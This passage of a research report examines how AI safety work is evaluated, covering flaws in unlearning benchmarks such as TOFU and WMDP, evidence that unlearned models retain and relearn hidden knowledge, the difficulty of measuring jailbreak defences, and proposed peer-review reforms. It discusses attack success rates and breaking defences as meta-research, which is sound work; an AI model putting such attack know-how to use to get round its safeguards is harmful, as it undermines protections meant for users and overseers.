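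Researchers can also see the test questions while they develop a method, which encourages solutions that fit the test. Thaker and colleagues built a filter for TOFU that searches each question and answer for the names of the forgotten authors and replaces the answer with a refusal if it finds one. It handled 399 of the 400 forget questions correctly and never blocked a retain question, although the underlying model still contained all the information. The filter would do much worse in practice, because people misspell names or describe someone without naming them.

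ECO did well on WMDP partly because of an accidental cue in the test prompts. The testing software puts a line stating the topic before each question, and that line usually contained the word "college" for retain questions but not for forget questions. When Thaker and colleagues removed the line, ECO's classifier was right only 37% of the time, worse than a coin toss. The ECO paper had claimed state-of-the-art results on four benchmarks, including WMDP. This can happen without cheating, because a classifier will use whatever feature separates the two sets, and ECO's developers had no hidden questions that would have exposed the problem.

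Thaker and colleagues found two papers in which researchers trained and tested on the same part of a safety dataset, even though it comes with a separate test set.

Some benchmarks are also vague about what the model should lose. WMDP's retain set includes college virology, which overlaps with the dangerous biology in its forget set. After unlearning with RMU, the model's virology score falls from 52.4% to 25.9%, about the same as guessing. This could be collateral damage or the natural result of successful unlearning, and the benchmark can't distinguish the two. RWKU has a similar conflict. It tests whether a model can forget a famous person and still know about closely related subjects, and none of the baseline methods tested did both well.

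A benchmark that uses one question format can miss knowledge that a model shows in another. Thaker and colleagues cite earlier work on the model that was supposed to forget *Harry Potter*. Its developers had trained it on sentence completions, but it could still answer multiple-choice questions about the books.

The position paper blames benchmark design for this overfitting and also mentions "community pressure to publish quickly". That supports the general complaint about publication incentives, but only as an opinion, because the experiments show that the benchmarks allow misleading gains, not why researchers pursue them. Limited time or an honest belief that the benchmark measures what matters could explain the same behaviour.

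### Follow-ups and replies from benchmark builders

A follow-up from the same group partly confirms the WMDP result. Hu and colleagues again replaced one wrong option, this time with a term chosen at random from a list of those common in the unlearning material. RMU's accuracy fell from 61.0% to 49.7%, a much smaller drop than before. Gradient ascent's accuracy rose from 57.8% to 58.5%, and the other methods they tested changed little or improved. This suggests that the collapse is a fault of RMU and its relatives, and that the size of the drop depends on the inserted term.

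Their results on joined questions look more general. With gradient ascent, ROUGE-L recall on retain questions fell from 0.31 to 0.14 on *Harry Potter*, from 0.23 to 0.06 on WMDP and from 0.25 to 0.09 on RWKU when they were joined to a forget question. But Hu and colleagues leave out an important control, because they don't report how much the original model's score drops on the same joined questions. In one of their examples, the original model states Euler's theorem in quite different words when the question is one of a pair, which would lower its score even without unlearning. The original model's score probably does drop, so the figures overstate the damage from unlearning by an unknown amount.

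Hu and colleagues also found that further training on harmless, loosely related text brought back some forgotten material. It raised the overlap between the gradient ascent model's answers about *Harry Potter* and the original model's from 0.29 to 0.49. Meaningless filler text had almost no effect in that case, and on RWKU it lowered the overlap for all three methods they tested, which doesn't fit their statement that relearning helped on every dataset and method. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), which compares ten methods, also warns that the standard scores can be misleading.

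*Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) argues that tests that appear to show unlearning has failed may themselves supply the missing information, through the prompt or extra training, so a model that answers correctly might have just learned the answer. The paper proposes that testers add as little information as possible and also test open-ended uses of the model. Hu and colleagues follow the first recommendation fairly well, since they kept the answers out of their training text, though a model could still infer some of them.

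Three of the TOFU benchmark's developers helped write a more constructive reply, *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025), which accepts that unlearning evaluations are fragmented and tests the metrics themselves. The team trained 30 small models on the facts that a TOFU model should forget and 30 on similar material without those facts. They then measured how well each metric separated the two groups, using the probability that a randomly chosen model with the knowledge scores higher than one without it, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. ROUGE, the wording measure above, got 0.79. Extraction Strength, which estimates how much of a memorised text a model can be led to reproduce, got 0.92 and was the best metric overall once they also counted how stable each metric was.

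Their relearning test partly answers the complaint about added information. They train two models on the forget set, the unlearned model and one that had never seen that data, and compare how far a metric moves in each. If it moves by 0.2 in the model new to the data and by 0.4 in the unlearned one, the metric scores 0.2 ÷ 0.4 = 0.5. If both models learn at the same speed, it scores 1. Only two of the 12 metrics reached 0.7, which suggests that many unlearned models had kept something that helped them recover.

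Dorna and colleagues then compared eight unlearning methods on TOFU, giving each 27 tuning runs. The table shows four of them and a reference model that never saw the forget set. The combined score is a harmonic mean, so a low score on any part lowers it more than it would lower an ordinary average. The last column gives the ordinary average, calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Forgetting | Privacy | Usefulness | Combined score | Ordinary average |
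|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never saw the forget set | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| AltPO | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| GradDiff | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 | 0.59 |

GradDiff, a variant of gradient ascent, ranks last of eight unlearning methods on the combined score but second on the ordinary average. Dorna and colleagues warn that different ranking schemes order the methods very differently, and they leave open which is best. An author with a new method can probably find a reasonable-looking scheme that favours it.

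Higher scores in the forgetting column are also not necessarily better. The reference model, which is as ignorant of the material as a model can be, scores only 0.31. GradDiff's 0.97 means that the model behaves abnormally on the forgotten material. This behaviour reveals that the model has been made to forget something, so its privacy score is close to zero. WMDP has no reference model for comparison, so an author can present extreme forgetting as success.

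Broken output can also be mistaken for forgetting. On WMDP, Hu and colleagues used the original model to measure how predictable each model's answers to harmless questions were, on a scale where 1 is perfectly predictable. The original model's own answers scored 1.4, while those from the model unlearned with gradient ascent scored 108, which suggests text close to gibberish. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) calls this kind of apparent forgetting spurious and prefers to have a language model judge the answers. Jailbreak research has found that these judges make mistakes, though gibberish should be easy to spot.

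Multiple-choice scores can hide differences in how models behave after unlearning. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025), a study of 12 methods, gives an example in which two methods move a model from the right option to the same wrong one. The multiple-choice benchmark WMDP would score them alike, but they behave differently when the model writes a free answer. The paper presents this as an illustration, not as evidence of how often it happens. *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning* (2026) reports that WMDP results can be unstable when the answer options change order. It proposes a new unlearning method and a new measure, in which a language model judges six aspects of the answers. The measure may be better, but researchers who introduce a method and a measure together have an interest in a measure that favours their method.

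Two years after the first criticisms, the field still hasn't agreed on an evaluation standard. A July 2026 survey, *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, says that inconsistent evaluation makes studies difficult to compare directly.

### Narrower problems or real ones

Rando and colleagues, in their ICML paper, think the problem is more fundamental than careless testing. Research on image classifiers mostly used a definition of robustness that anyone could check. A classifier is robust on a picture if it gives the same label to every version in which no pixel has changed by more than 8/255 of its range. This definition doesn't cover attackers who can change pictures in other ways, but it does let researchers compare two defences on equal terms.

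Jailbreak defences are hard to evaluate because "harmful" has no formal definition, any text could be an attack, and companies change their models without announcing it. Unlearning has also become less clearly defined, since it now often means removing a whole subject while keeping related science. Rando and colleagues list seven difficulties in defining, solving and evaluating problems, and find six of them in unlearning and six in jailbreaks.

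They propose that each paper state whether it aims to demonstrate a real vulnerability or advance scientific understanding, so that reviewers can judge it by the appropriate standard. A paper demonstrating a vulnerability could use a loose definition as long as the potential harm is clear, while a paper advancing understanding should study a formal sub-problem that others can measure. A paper that raises attack success on a familiar benchmark by a few points would do poorly by either standard, since the vulnerability is already known and the benchmark isn't a formal problem. The proposal would take little effort to try, although authors could pick whichever label has the easier standard.

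Schwinn and colleagues would simplify further. They would test attacks on narrow behaviours that software can recognise, such as using a slur, which removes the need for an unreliable judge. They also suggest training a model to reveal a key only when it receives a particular input. Researchers would then know in advance that a successful attack exists and could measure how close each method comes to finding it. They want academics to work mainly on open-weight models and public leaderboards, and to stop competing to set records on companies' latest products.

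They also give good reasons for doubt. Some image defences that resisted small pixel changes failed under changes of colour or weather, which the definition of the threat left out. In practice, attackers face whole systems, with filters and monitoring around the model. People have also found weaknesses in language models that automated tests missed. Research on new uses, such as autonomous agents, often has to identify the threats before anyone can define them. Models improve so quickly that a solution to a simplified problem may be obsolete by the time it appears.

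Rando and colleagues also present the view that researchers should study unbounded problems, because real attackers face no limit on how much they can change an image's pixels and the field has finally moved past toy problems. They reasonably argue that the lack of bounds makes progress hard to measure, but this doesn't show that the work is worthless. A company deciding whether to release a model has to make some judgment about unlimited attackers, even if no conference paper can settle the question.

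Rando and colleagues respond to claims that real systems are improving much as Rando's blog post did, by arguing that the worst case has barely changed. If a harmful answer used to appear once in 100 attempts and now appears once in 10,000, casual users will see far fewer harmful answers, but someone who makes 50,000 independent attempts still has a 99% chance of getting one. Whether the drop counts as progress depends on how many people would make 50,000 attempts and whether the provider would notice.

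Better-defined problems could make the publication incentive better or worse. Image robustness had about the clearest definition in the field, and leading conferences still accepted dozens of defences that failed. Researchers tested their own defences, and a precise number made a weak test look convincing. But the clear definition also made the failure hard to dispute when somebody else got around a defence. When someone breaks a jailbreak defence, its developers can always reply that the attack was out of scope or the answer wasn't really harmful.

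TOFU is similarly mixed. It specifies exactly what to forget, and a name filter nearly solves it, but that specification also allowed its developers to show that GradDiff had overshot. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms, a more accurate measure justifies a stronger reward, which also draws more work away from whatever is still unmeasured. Hidden test questions would reduce tailoring to the benchmark, and a target that authors must match, like the reference model's 0.31, gives them less to gain from pushing a number higher. Neither would lead researchers to look for threats that the benchmark doesn't cover.

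Some of the advice from Schwinn and colleagues could strengthen the incentive to design defences for the test. They still consider adaptive attacks crucial, but they also want new defences tested against a broad, well-documented set of attacks, and reviewers to discourage attacks without public code. This would make results easier to reproduce and would catch careless defences. But the set of attacks would still be a static test, though a longer one, and an author who wanted first place on the leaderboard would start by designing a defence against those attacks.

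## Changes to peer review that have been proposed or tried

Researchers can improve a benchmark or equalise the number of attempts on their own, but only the people who run conferences and journals can change what earns a publication. They have tried several changes and researchers have proposed others, each of which affects at least one of the four mechanisms behind the complaint about safety research: experiments that need few resources, reviewers' demand for numbers, their preference for novelty, and the difficulty of showing that a defence works.

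| Reform | Mechanism it targets | Status in October 2026 | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journal that judges correctness | Novelty, numbers | Running since 2022 | Output, acceptance rates, speed |
| Track for benchmarks and evaluation | Novelty | At NeurIPS since 2021 | Growth of the track |
| Reproducibility challenge | Novelty | Since 2018, a NeurIPS track in 2026 | Eight editions, few certified papers |
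| Label for negative results | Novelty, numbers | New at NeurIPS in 2026 | First decisions in September |
| Registered proposals that anyone may test | Novelty, defences | Proposal for software engineering | Survey comments |
| Track for refutations | Novelty | Proposal | Case histories, one sample paper |
| Evidence standards for best-score claims | Numbers | Proposal | Audit of ten leaderboards |
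| Reviewing centred on ideas | Numbers, cost | Proposal | Older papers that fit the scheme |
| Audits and rewards for careful reviewers | Proxy review, which favours numbers | Mostly proposals | A simulation |

The schemes already running publish figures on how many papers they handle. Measuring their effect is harder, because it requires knowing what the same researchers would have written without them.

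### Judging whether the claims hold

*Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), a journal that opened for submissions in March 2022, has largely removed novelty from its acceptance decisions. TMLR's *Acceptance Criteria* ask reviewers whether accurate and convincing evidence supports the claims, and whether some of the journal's readers would be interested in the findings. Reviewers may not reject a paper because its method isn't novel enough or doesn't set a new best score. If they are unsure whether anyone would be interested, they should assume someone would. When the evidence falls short of a claim, the authors can run more experiments or reduce the claim, which suits papers on defences that stop most attacks but not all. TMLR recognises importance separately, through certifications such as "Featured".

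TMLR published 908 papers in 2024, up from 550 the year before, according to the *2024 TMLR Annual Report* (Cho, Kamath and colleagues, 2024). The journal accepted 69% of the papers that reached a decision, or 51% of all submissions. The equivalent rates at ICLR 2026 were 39% and 27.4%. Authors may send the two venues different kinds of work, so the gap doesn't measure how lenient TMLR's reviewers are.

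Transactions on Machine Learning Research (TMLR), which forbids reviewers to demand a novel method, gave 22 papers a certification for reproducibility work in 2024, up from 8 in 2023. Those 22 were 2.4% of the year's papers. The certifications may miss some replications, but the low share suggests that reviewers' preference for novelty isn't the only reason replications are scarce. Researchers may expect employers to care more about conference papers, or they may prefer to invent things. Reviewers may also ignore the rules. In *Position: Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) mention a researcher who chose TMLR because it invites reproducibility studies and still had to push back hard against indifferent reviewers.

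Review time matters to students who need a publication before applying for jobs. Cho and colleagues put TMLR's median wait for a decision on a conference-length paper at 97 days, compared with 126 at NeurIPS. But TMLR's submissions rose from about 100 to about 150 a month while its pool of reviewers shrank slightly. An independent audit, *How Long Do TMLR Decisions Actually Take?*, found that the median time between the third review and the decision was about six and a half weeks, and that most papers exceeded the journal's documented timeline.

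A TMLR paper has become a more valuable credential. TMLR entered Scopus, a major journal index, in January 2025, and some universities count only papers in such indexes. In October 2025, TMLR joined a scheme that lets authors present journal papers at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR (TMLR, 2026). NeurIPS will present 88 journal papers this December, 64 of them from TMLR (NeurIPS, 2026).

Authors can exploit TMLR's standard by narrowing a claim until it is true but nearly uninformative. For example, a static test can fully support the claim "Our method stops these five attacks on this model." TMLR's *Submission Guidelines and Editorial Policies* exclude papers that merely re-implement an existing idea, but a slightly different defence with a modest claim would probably be accepted. The journal therefore makes honest, limited defences easier to publish but gives no one a reason to attack them.

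### Credit for benchmarks and for criticising them

NeurIPS created its Datasets and Benchmarks track in 2021. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, the founders thought the main track offered too few incentives for such work, as shown by the lack of papers, and that its criteria might not suit datasets. NeurIPS says the track has grown consistently since. This is some evidence that researchers do more of a kind of work once it has its own track, although submissions to the whole conference also more than doubled between 2021 and 2025.

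The track may also increase the demand for numerical results. Each new benchmark starts with low scores and no history, so the next author can easily claim a record on it. Unlearning research gained at least five benchmarks for language models in about two years and still has no agreed standard. Nobody has shown that the track caused this, and one of its papers, *OpenUnlearning*, brought scattered methods and metrics together. But an author could produce benchmarks much as others produce jailbreaks, by changing the list of requests and reporting new scores for familiar models.

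For 2026, NeurIPS renamed its Datasets and Benchmarks track "Evaluations and Datasets" and broadened its scope to include the study of evaluation itself (NeurIPS, 2026). The call for papers includes stress-testing and auditing in its definition of evaluation, and accepted papers appear in the conference proceedings. One of the examples NeurIPS gives authors is a 2025 study of AI in healthcare that reports negative results from experiments on evaluation. A study showing that jailbreak judges do barely better than guessing would also fit that description.

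This is probably the 2026 change that best suits safety research's measurement problems, because critics don't need to offer a better method. They may still want to promote one, though, and a researcher who attacks the standard unlearning score while proposing a replacement has an incentive to find the old score worse than it is.

### Replication as a conference track

Joelle Pineau started the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge (MLRC) at ICLR 2018. Volunteers picked a published paper, tried to reproduce it and reported the results, and some university courses based their teaching on the exercise. The organisers explain in NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* that the usual standard of novelty gives such work little credit, so they gradually gave it more recognition. They moved the reports from a specialist journal to TMLR in 2023, showed some as posters at NeurIPS, and held their own conference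 at Princeton in 2025. In 2026 the challenge becomes an official track at NeurIPS.

NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* describes a track for papers already accepted by TMLR, and a committee checks that each one fits. The track is open to successful and failed replications, studies of whether a finding holds in new settings, and work that uses AI to replicate papers. The papers stay in TMLR rather than entering the NeurIPS proceedings, and authors present them only in Sydney, one of the conference's three host cities this year. The organisers planned to notify authors on 7 October 2026, so it is too early to know who took part or whether the track attracted new work.

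The rules exclude some of the safety results that most need checking, because a submission has to concern work that leading conferences or journals published in 2025 or later. Jailbreak researchers still rely on the GCG attack from 2023 and HarmBench from 2024, and the unlearning benchmarks TOFU and WMDP are also from 2024. A paper that re-tested only these would not qualify, but one that used them to re-test a 2025 method would.

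The journal's standards also partly conflict with the track's welcome for confirmations. TMLR's example of a submission that reviewers may reject is a class report that re-runs a paper's experiments without finding any general lesson. A paper that repeated a jailbreak comparison and got the same ranking might be rejected for the same reason. The rule protects against the careless replications that took over in Kohrt's version of the Smaldino and McElreath model, but it also gives authors a reason to add a new model or a surprising failure to a plain confirmation.

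Many conferences also ask authors to complete a reproducibility checklist covering such things as code, data and settings. Organisers could easily add the number of attempts per request and the judge's error rate, which would fix several faults in reported attack success. A checklist makes replication easier but doesn't reward anyone for doing it, so a paper with a complete checklist may still never be replicated.

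### Negative results and plans judged in advance

Workshops were an early outlet for experiments that didn't work. The workshop series *I Can't Believe It's Not Better* has collected unexpected negative results in machine learning since 2020. A workshop paper usually earns much less credit than a main-track paper, so workshops do more to help researchers publish negative results they already have than to influence what they work on next.

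Papers with the Negative Results label in the NeurIPS main track can earn full credit, but they must meet a high standard. Under the NeurIPS guidelines, reviewers should look for deeper analysis than a report that an experiment failed, and the result has to surprise people and change how they approach an important question. Authors don't have to propose a remedy, which helps anyone who can break a defence without knowing how to repair it. The two model papers that NeurIPS lists are famous. One proved that several reasonable definitions of fairness cannot all hold at once, and the other undermined the standard explanation of why neural networks work on new data.

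A safety paper showing that popular unlearning benchmarks give high scores to a name filter might meet that standard, but a paper showing that an eleventh defence fails like the previous ten would not, because by then nobody would be surprised. People who might use that defence still need to know that it fails. The label therefore rewards the first paper to show that a type of method fails, but does little to encourage routine checking. Authors can't change the label after submission, and some will exaggerate how widely held the belief they are refuting was.

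Reviewers can also judge a study before its results exist. In a registered report, they accept a study based on its question and design, so the authors have less reason to hide a disappointing outcome. Workshops at NeurIPS tried versions of this in 2020 and 2021, but the main programme still judges finished papers. Some software engineering conferences accept registered reports, though usually outside the main track.

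Massacci and Mbaka (2026), in *On the Abolition of the "ICSE Paper"*, propose that the International Conference on Software Engineering (ICSE) stop publishing ordinary papers. Authors would instead submit a "Registered Proposal" containing an idea, a detailed method and a plan for analysing the results. A year later anyone, including rivals, could submit a short "Results Report" on an experiment that follows the plan. Both would be main-track papers. Reviewers who tried to change an accepted plan at the second stage would lose their role. Existing registered reports reserve that stage for the original authors, which Massacci and Mbaka consider a mistake because inventors then test their own inventions. They would bet that most ideas will disappoint when somebody else tests them.

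Their evidence consists of comments from the survey that Cusati and Brown also used. They list 53 statements that mention novelty, rigour or replication. These are fair evidence of what people complain about, but they don't test the remedy. They also don't estimate how many proposals would attract a tester. If researchers could freely choose which proposals to test, fashionable ideas might get five reports and most others none. An author could also register several ideas a year and leave all the testing to other people.

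The scheme would be unusually useful for testing defences. Suppose a group registers a defence for a named open-weight model and claims that attackers who know the design, with 100 attempts per request, will succeed on fewer than 10% of requests. The following year, three teams try to break it. At present, a team that spends two weeks on this and fails has little to publish, although its failure is some of the best evidence that the defence works. With results reports, the team would have a paper whether or not its attack succeeded.

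A friend of the defence's developers could also abuse the credit for failing by making a feeble attempt and reporting that the defence held. Reviewers would need to tell a serious attack from a token one, which they already find difficult. One precaution would be to have every team run a common set of standard attacks before its own. The year's delay is another drawback, because the defended model may be out of use by the time the reports appear.

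### A track for refutations

Machine learning conferences have few ways to correct a paper after they accept it. They have no editors who can retract it and generally no procedure for attaching a correction. ICLR allows public comments, but few people see them. Schaeffer and colleagues give examples of the consequences. In 2022, ICML gave an award to a paper that claimed a technique for shrinking datasets also protected privacy. Carlini and colleagues responded that the technique protected privacy no better than a naive baseline, and that one assumption in the proof was stronger than the result. In another case, a researcher discovered that a much-discussed training algorithm had been compared with a badly tuned rival, but reported this only on Twitter because a publication would have brought no credit.

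Even published criticism may go unread. One response to a well-known 2019 paper on adversarial examples (altered inputs that fool classifiers) has 2% as many citations as the paper it criticises.

Schaeffer and colleagues propose a "Refutations and Critiques" track at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, probably starting with a pilot. They chose the name over "reproducibility" because a result can be reproducible and still support a misleading conclusion. For example, several papers predicted that AI models would degrade rapidly as they trained on other models' output. Critics accepted that this followed from the papers' assumptions, but one of those assumptions was that developers would throw away all earlier data. With a realistic mixture of real and generated data, the damage was small or absent.

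The design would differ from the main track in several ways:

- Reviewers would judge a critique by its rigour, whether it addresses a central claim, whether it helps future research, and how influential the criticised work is. They would reject quibbles and complaints about attribution.
- The criticised authors would get a chance to respond, and organisers would probably invite them to take part in the review.
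- Review might not be fully anonymous, since the evidence may include public exchanges between the two sides.
- The conference would link each critique to the original paper, as journals do with corrections.

As a sample submission, they wrote a critique of a paper that ICLR selected for an oral presentation in 2025. They re-examined the published evidence, ran further experiments with the original code and concluded that the evidence didn't support the paper's central claim. The critique hasn't been through the review they propose, in which the researchers being criticized would respond.

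Schaeffer and colleagues discuss three objections to a track for refutations. The first is that good refutations already reach the main track, as one on reinforcement learning did, but they think reviewers there are often indifferent to the criticised work and occasionally connected to it. The second is that the track might encourage petty or hostile papers, which its criteria are meant to keep out. The third is that refutations can be wrong. In their example, from safety research, a team claimed that a new defence for image classifiers was not robust, then found errors in its own experiments and had to revise the claim. This is a good argument for letting criticised researchers reply before a refutation is published.

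Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that much of their case for a refutations track rests on anecdotes, and that most of these have two sides. They also wrote several of the refutations they describe, so they would benefit from the track. Their diagnosis fits some parts of safety research better than others. Breaking a published defence can already earn main-track credit, as when ICML published the 2018 paper by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner that got around most of the nine defences it examined. A paper showing that an attack's reported gain came from extra attempts, or that a benchmark's judge is unreliable, is harder to publish.

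The rule about influence would also steer critics toward famous papers, so defences that few people cite but a company might adopt would get little scrutiny. Successful replications would be welcome in principle, but the proposal describes the most valuable submissions as those that "substantially shift" what people believe, which a successful replication can hardly do. Safety researchers lack findings that a defence survived a determined attack, and this track would give such findings less credit than the NeurIPS reproducibility track does.

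A refutations track would miss vague claims altogether. Schaeffer and colleagues quote Carlini's complaint that nobody could write a paper breaking a privacy method because its inventors never defined privacy. Jailbreak defences that don't define harm can't be refuted either. The track could still lead authors to define their claims more precisely in order to look credible, but they might as easily learn to stay vague.

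### Changing what reviewers ask for

Some proposals would keep the existing tracks and change the standard of evidence. Oh wants conferences to adopt guidelines under which authors claim the state of the art only when their results show more than a higher average. An author whose method wins on average but loses on most tasks would say so. Authors could run all three of Oh's tests on results they already have, so following the guidelines would take almost no extra work. Oh thinks conferences have to set the standard because a single author who describes a result modestly is at a disadvantage against authors who don't.

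Oh's thresholds are lenient. They require the winner to do better on 60% of tasks, while earlier statistical advice recommended 75%. But authors could meet any threshold by choosing tasks that resemble each other, or by leaving out a dataset on which they lose. The reform also wouldn't affect most papers, since most don't claim the state of the art in their abstracts, even at major conferences. For jailbreak papers, rules on attempts and judges would probably achieve more, because they would change the reported numbers.

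*Position: Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research* (Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026) proposes putting less emphasis on performance scores. Authors would state an idea about how or why a system behaves as it does, along with a "signature", a measurable pattern that should appear in a real model if the idea is right. They would then design an experiment to look for that pattern, including a case where it should be absent. Reviewers would judge the idea's clarity and scope separately from performance, and would not reject a paper mainly because it lacks a new best score.

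For example, a paper on unlearning might test the idea that current methods hide knowledge without removing it. If they do, an unlearned model should relearn the material faster than a model that never saw it. The relearning test by Dorna and colleagues is close to this. A student could run it on a small model and learn something about every method of that type without ranking them.

Diaz-Rodriguez argues that such experiments would also help researchers with small budgets, because reviewers currently treat size and complexity as signs of seriousness. The paper's examples are successful older studies that fit the scheme, such as one that predicted how very wide neural networks behave early in training. They show that good work can fit the scheme, but nobody has tried it as a reviewing rule.

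The main risk of asking reviewers to put more weight on the appeal of an idea is that they agree less about ideas than about numbers, so decisions could become noisier. Cortes and Lawrence found that individual taste already accounts for much of the variation in NeurIPS scores. The change could also favour people who write well. Unless authors had registered a prediction, they could run an experiment first and then present whatever they found as the result they had predicted. New instructions may not change much, since many ICML reviewers broke the rules on language models.

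### Rewarding defences that last

Zhang argues that the field should reward defence research better, but leaves the choice of intervention to future work. Zhang's suggestions are general, such as more realistic tests of defences and clearer paths from an idea to a working product.

Zhang answers two objections. The first is that a young field needs attacks to map the threats. Zhang concedes that some areas may still need them, and that attack research can even show a threat to be weaker than people feared. But researchers have studied adversarial examples, model theft and attacks that reveal training data for years, and Zhang argues that another attack in these areas adds less than a better defence would. The second objection is that the field has enough ideas for defences but lacks people to put them into practice, because many defences slow a system down or need new hardware. Zhang accepts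 this for some areas and widens the proposal to include engineering, benchmark maintenance, and ways for companies to share what they have learned. Zhang adds that defences companies keep private don't give researchers any shared knowledge of what works.

Zhang's data give reason for caution about the simplest remedy, accepting more defence papers. In that sample, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR already publish slightly more defences than attacks. Many published defences have also failed when others tested them. A quota or special track would reward the number of defences, and authors could fill it most easily with papers that rely on static tests. Researchers would then have more defences without knowing any better which ones to trust.

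A conference could avoid this by rewarding defences that survive attack. For example, it could invite independent teams to attack accepted defences and, after two years, certify those that held up, much as TMLR certifies papers after acceptance. At the earlier rough estimate of $4,800 in wages to attack one defence, testing 100 a year would cost $480,000, which is a lot for volunteers but little for the companies that would use the results. The organisers would have to require a minimum number of serious attempts, because an obscure defence can survive by attracting no attackers. Doctoral students who need credit sooner may still find two years too long to wait.

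Liu and colleagues outline a similar scheme for claims in general. Authors would list their main claims with feasible tests, and anyone could earn a reward for a successful reproduction, a decisive counterexample or a correction. Confirmations and refutations would have to meet the same standard. A separate forecasting market would help identify the claims that most need checking and guide how a replication budget is spent. The scheme suits claims about attack success on a fixed model well, since a test can settle them. Liu and colleagues warn that small, easily tested claims might crowd out difficult questions, and they would leave claims with no near-term test to expert reviewers.

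### Paying for careful review

Most of these reforms depend on reviewers who check what they read. Schaeffer and colleagues list incentives that conferences already use, such as free registration for the best reviewers and the threat to reject papers by authors who review badly, though they say organisers seldom carry out that threat. NeurIPS's *Reflecting on the 2025 Review Process from the Datasets and Benchmarks Chairs* (2025) describes how the datasets chairs joined the effort to deal with late and low-quality reviews.

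The author-reviewer game allows an estimate of how strong such measures would have to be. Suppose organisers pay for careful reviews of a share, a, of all submissions, and these reviews decide the outcome. Liu and colleagues show that the advantage of acceptance-oriented work then becomes

α + β × (1 − a) × y

where y is still the share of volunteers who review by proxy. Even if all of them do, exploratory work pays better once a exceeds 1 + α/β. In the earlier invented example, α was −0.5 and β was 4, so organisers would have to audit more than 87.5% of submissions. For a conference as large as ICLR 2026, that is about 17,000 papers. Liu and colleagues' own illustrative numbers give 75%.

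Audits become useless if acceptance-oriented work takes little enough effort. When AI halved that effort in the earlier example, α rose to zero and the threshold rose to 100%. If the effort fell any further, acceptance-oriented work would be the more attractive choice even if every review were careful. Organisers would then have to change the payoff, for instance by rewarding validated exploratory work more. They could also limit how much people submit, as ICLR has done for 2027, although its limit of 20 papers per author probably affects few people.

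Rewarding careful reviewers seems to take fewer resources. In the same example, reviewers gained 2x − 1 units from proxy review, where x is the share of authors doing acceptance-oriented work. A reward of more than one unit, or slightly more than the effort they save on a single paper, would make careful review worthwhile even if all authors did acceptance-oriented work. But reviewers in the example already value careful work at 4 units. If they valued it at 2, the reward would have to exceed 3.

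Organisers would also have to tell which reviews are careful. Since people tend to rate padded reviews more highly, a bonus based on ratings could encourage longer ones. Liu and colleagues would instead reward checks that others can verify, such as an error the reviewer found. They suggest that AI agents examine different parts of a paper and assemble the evidence, while paid human volunteers settle the important disputes and inspect a random sample of the rest. They haven't simulated this, and they caution that several agents built on the same model don't count as independent.

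In the game, a temporary reward can have a permanent effect, but only if it lasts long enough. Liu and colleagues started one simulation with 80% of authors doing acceptance-oriented work and 80% of reviewers judging by proxy, then added a reward 1.5 times the threshold. When they withdrew it before 43 units of model time, the community returned to its old habits. When they withdrew it at 43 units or later, enough people had changed for careful review and exploratory work to sustain each other without it. Smaller rewards could keep a mostly careful community careful, but they often failed to change one that wasn't.

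The simulation's time units don't correspond to months or years, so organisers can't use it to work out how long to pay. It does suggest that they should decide when to stop paying based on how authors and reviewers behave, not on a date or a budget. NeurIPS calls its reproducibility track an experiment. If few safety researchers submit replications in the first year, the reward could be too small, or supervisors and employers might not yet have begun to count such papers, and only a longer trial could distinguish the two.
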